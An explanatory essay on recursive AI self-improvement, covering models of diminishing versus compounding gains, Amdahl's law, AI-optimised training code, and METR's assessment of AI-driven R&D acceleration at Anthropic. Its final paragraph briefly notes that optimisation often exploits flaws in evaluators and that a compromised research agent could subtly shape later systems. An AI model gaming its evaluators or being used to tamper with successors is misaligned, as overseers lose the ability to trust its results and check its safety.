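Suppose a program's first round of self-improvement makes it 10% better, and each later gain is half the one before. The gains then add up to

$$10\% + 5\% + 2.5\% + \dots = \frac{10\%}{1-\tfrac12} = 20\%$$

If the first round improves the program by 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the program never gets more than about 20% better, however many rounds it runs (21% if the gains compound). If every round improves it by 10%, its performance grows exponentially and doubles about every seven rounds. If the percentage gain increases each round, performance grows at an increasing rate.

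| Size of each gain compared with the last | Performance after 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 1.21 times the start | 1.21 times |
| Equal | 2.6 times | 6.7 times |
| One tenth larger | 4.4 times | 134 times |

The gains from Yampolskiy's self-optimising compiler shrink from 20% in the first round to 3% in the second. If they kept shrinking at that ratio, the compiler would end up about 24% faster than it started. Eurisko also stalled.

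The first few rounds are a poor guide to the outcome. A program whose gains start at 50% and halve each round more than doubles its performance in three rounds, but it will stop just short of 2.4 times the start. A program whose gains start at 1% and grow by a tenth each round is only 3% better after three rounds, but it overtakes the first program in round 25. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) develops this point with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. Fast progress can therefore occur without self-amplification, which can itself begin before anybody notices an acceleration.

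### The bottleneck rule

Gains can shrink even if the system keeps getting better at its own part of the work. If AI makes a share $p$ of a project $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

A research project might need five days of programming and five days of waiting for experiments. If AI does the programming ten times as fast, the project takes 5.5 days instead of ten, an 82% gain in speed. A second tenfold improvement in programming cuts the time to 5.05 days, a gain of 9%, and a third adds less than 1%. Even instant programming would only double the project's speed, because the experiments would still take five days. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl.

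The rule assumes that the work stays the same, but researchers can often rearrange it. If programming took little time, they might analyse old results more thoroughly and run fewer experiments. The limit of two applies only if the five days of waiting are unavoidable.

### AI-written training code

The self-improvement loop matters most if it changes the model's weights, which it can do by improving the training code. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a 23% speedup for a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini, and that this cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models, so existing Gemini models helped speed up the training of later ones.

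The two percentages differ because of the bottleneck rule. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. To save 1% of the total, it must have accounted for roughly 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. The faster routine freed some computing time, which Google could use for a better model, but it did not by itself make Gemini better at writing the next routine.

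Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports much larger speed-ups on a test in which a model optimises code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic measured its own models, and the results depend on how much room for improvement the original code left, which is less in a company's real training code.

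The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, suggests how hard it is to improve well-optimised code. According to The Decoder's report on a METR study of the contest, 82 steps had together made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. At that rate, the full speed-up took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. METR then had six AI models start from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 to spend. AI agents' contributions have so far been small.

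*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the fruit it can reach, and people still have to pick the rest. This would explain how a model could make unoptimised code 52 times as fast but add little to a contest that people had worked on for years. The fifth premise depends on whether each new model brings enough new improvements within reach to make up for those already made.

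### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn that question into a condition. They call $A$ the efficiency of the algorithms, which rises when a model needs less computation in training to reach the same level. By one measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, algorithmic progress had raised $A$ by a factor of 700 by 2026. $\dot A$ is the rate at which researchers add to $A$, and $C$ stands for the capabilities of the resulting AI. Progress accelerates without any additional people or computers if

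$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\;\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity changes when the second rises by 1%. The first term covers ordinary research, in which earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. The product covers the new loop, in which better algorithms improve AI, which then finds more algorithms.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first term is 0.6. Making algorithms 1% better then increases researchers' yearly gains by only 0.6%, so the percentage growth rate falls as the easy ideas run out. If 1% better algorithms raise capabilities by 0.5%, and each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by 0.6%, the loop adds 0.3. The total is 0.9, and the growth rate still falls. If AI becomes more useful for research, so that the 0.6 in the loop rises to 1, the total is 1.1 and the growth rate rises. Good's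 conclusion therefore doesn't follow automatically. Even if machines did all the research, growth could fade if the difficulty of finding new ideas increased quickly enough.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated where AI stood in September 2026. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggested a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a factor of 2.4, but productivity would have to rise by a factor of about 4 to keep up with the growing difficulty of the research.

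They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the 9% has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them add that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more skeptical, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is to sustain itself. He uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong, so the answer depends heavily on the inputs. Naam argues that progress keeps getting harder and that AI developers need exponentially more resources to maintain their pace, so better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. He concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

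### What METR found at Anthropic

Both estimates relied on public information. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures showing that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The share also doesn't translate directly into speed. If that 26% had taken no time and nothing else had changed, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast, but people also use Claude for much of the remaining 74%.

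That month, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the company's tests of the model, reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. The card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Meanwhile, METR was examining the company's internal data. It had access from 12 August to 29 October, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Mowshowitz quotes its main findings at length:

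- On well-specified tasks, Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.
- On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A majority of it today is probably due to AI, although other causes played a large role in late 2025.

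METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the added pace, then without AI Anthropic would now be moving at 1.2 times its old pace instead of twice.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had given a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR also warns that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could exaggerate the acceleration.

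Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a different objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord argued that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and that after adjusting for this jump, progress was only 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the main evidence Anthropic had not redacted.

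The redactions make this hard to settle. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster, and he accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to check (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the critic Eryk Salvaggio points out that the report came out shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. He also asks what the "self" is supposed to be. In this case, it would have to be a company, including its researchers and computers as well as its models.

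Some evidence does not depend on the redacted material. Rodriguez mentions that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. However, Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with competitors' models rather than its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may partly have been catching up.

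Anthropic has since changed its assessment, so the finding in the Opus 5.5 card was out of date within about two months. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI makes progress about twice as fast as before. Its August report put the speed-up below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed their early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has now said in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed the twofold threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

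### From faster progress to accelerating progress

The fifth premise requires compounding, which means better models must keep progress from slowing as research gets harder, or speed it up further. A doubled pace does not yet meet this requirement. If Anthropic's progress stayed at twice its old rate, AI would have raised the speed once, and capabilities would keep growing exponentially at the new rate.

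Cotra (2026) uses a three-step calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to argue that sustaining the doubled pace is already demanding.

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Suppose each used to add one unit a year. To double the total from two to four while compute still adds one, algorithms must add three. Cotra therefore estimates that algorithmic progress has to become 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Since it is uncertain how much of the speed-up is due to AI, she uses a range of 2 to 3.
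2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two are equally important, output is proportional to the square root of labour times the computing power for experiments. If that computing power doesn't grow any faster than before, labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner. Just to maintain the new pace, the boost from AI has to keep growing, so Cotra thinks it may now be about ten times.

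In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own boost from the best internal model at about 12 times, and Cotra notes the close fit. But METR considers these polls very weak evidence, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that people struggle to judge such effects accurately. A person who finishes a task 12 times as fast may also be doing tasks that wouldn't have been worth doing before.

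If the acceleration does compound, it could be rapid. Rodriguez gives the example of two years of progress taking one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. Each period is half the previous one, like the gains in the first model, so infinitely many would fit into two years. Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. This extrapolation assumes that the speed-up keeps growing without hitting a bottleneck. Still, METR's report changed the minds of people who had expected less. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year and now says he was seriously wrong.

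OpenAI also expects AI to take over more of the research. Its September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, describes a system it calls an automated research intern, which does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* cites OpenAI's aim of building an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure research output. Naam sees a weak feedback loop in OpenAI's data.

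### Evaluation, computing power and human review

Smaller gains take more tasks to detect, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks. If detecting an improvement of two percentage points takes about 5,000 tasks per version, detecting one point takes about 20,000 and half a point about 80,000. Testing is therefore a greater bottleneck for a system whose improvement is already slowing down.

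It is also unclear what to test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, an essay from May 2026, argues that a system can't learn to solve problems without a source of problems, and that the only source is slow and expensive contact with the real world. If so, automated research inside a data centre could produce an AI that is excellent at optimising training code without becoming generally more capable. Cunningham and colleagues likewise distinguish narrow gains in AI research from gains in a broad range of useful work. Anthropic's index can't settle whether narrow gains lead to broad ones, because it measures tasks with answers that are easy to check.

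Computing power may be a more serious limit, because researchers need it to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. How serious depends largely on whether labour can substitute for experiments. In Cotra's square-root model, making labour 100 times as productive speeds up the discovery of algorithms tenfold, even with the same computing power. Under the bottleneck rule, if experiments take half of the time and nobody can shorten them, more labour can at most double the speed. Real research is presumably somewhere in between, since better researchers choose better experiments but still need to run them.

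METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would hold Anthropic back significantly over the next 12 months. However, it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The analysis behind the conclusion is redacted. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on ever more computing power, and that electricity and capital could eventually limit its supply.

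People are still involved at every stage. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at RAND write in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026) that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. At the end of November, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in its *Technical primer* that AI systems propose and test ideas in some projects, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

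If choosing and judging take a tenth of researchers' time, AI that did everything else instantly would make research only ten times as fast. A company could remove this limit by checking less, which wouldn't relieve a shortage of chips. That would be risky, given how often search and training have produced solutions that exploit flaws in their evaluators. Sarma and colleagues add that AI research agents have access to a company's most sensitive code, so somebody who compromised one could subtly influence later systems. A shorter development cycle also leaves people less time to find out whether a model is safe before it helps to build the next one.
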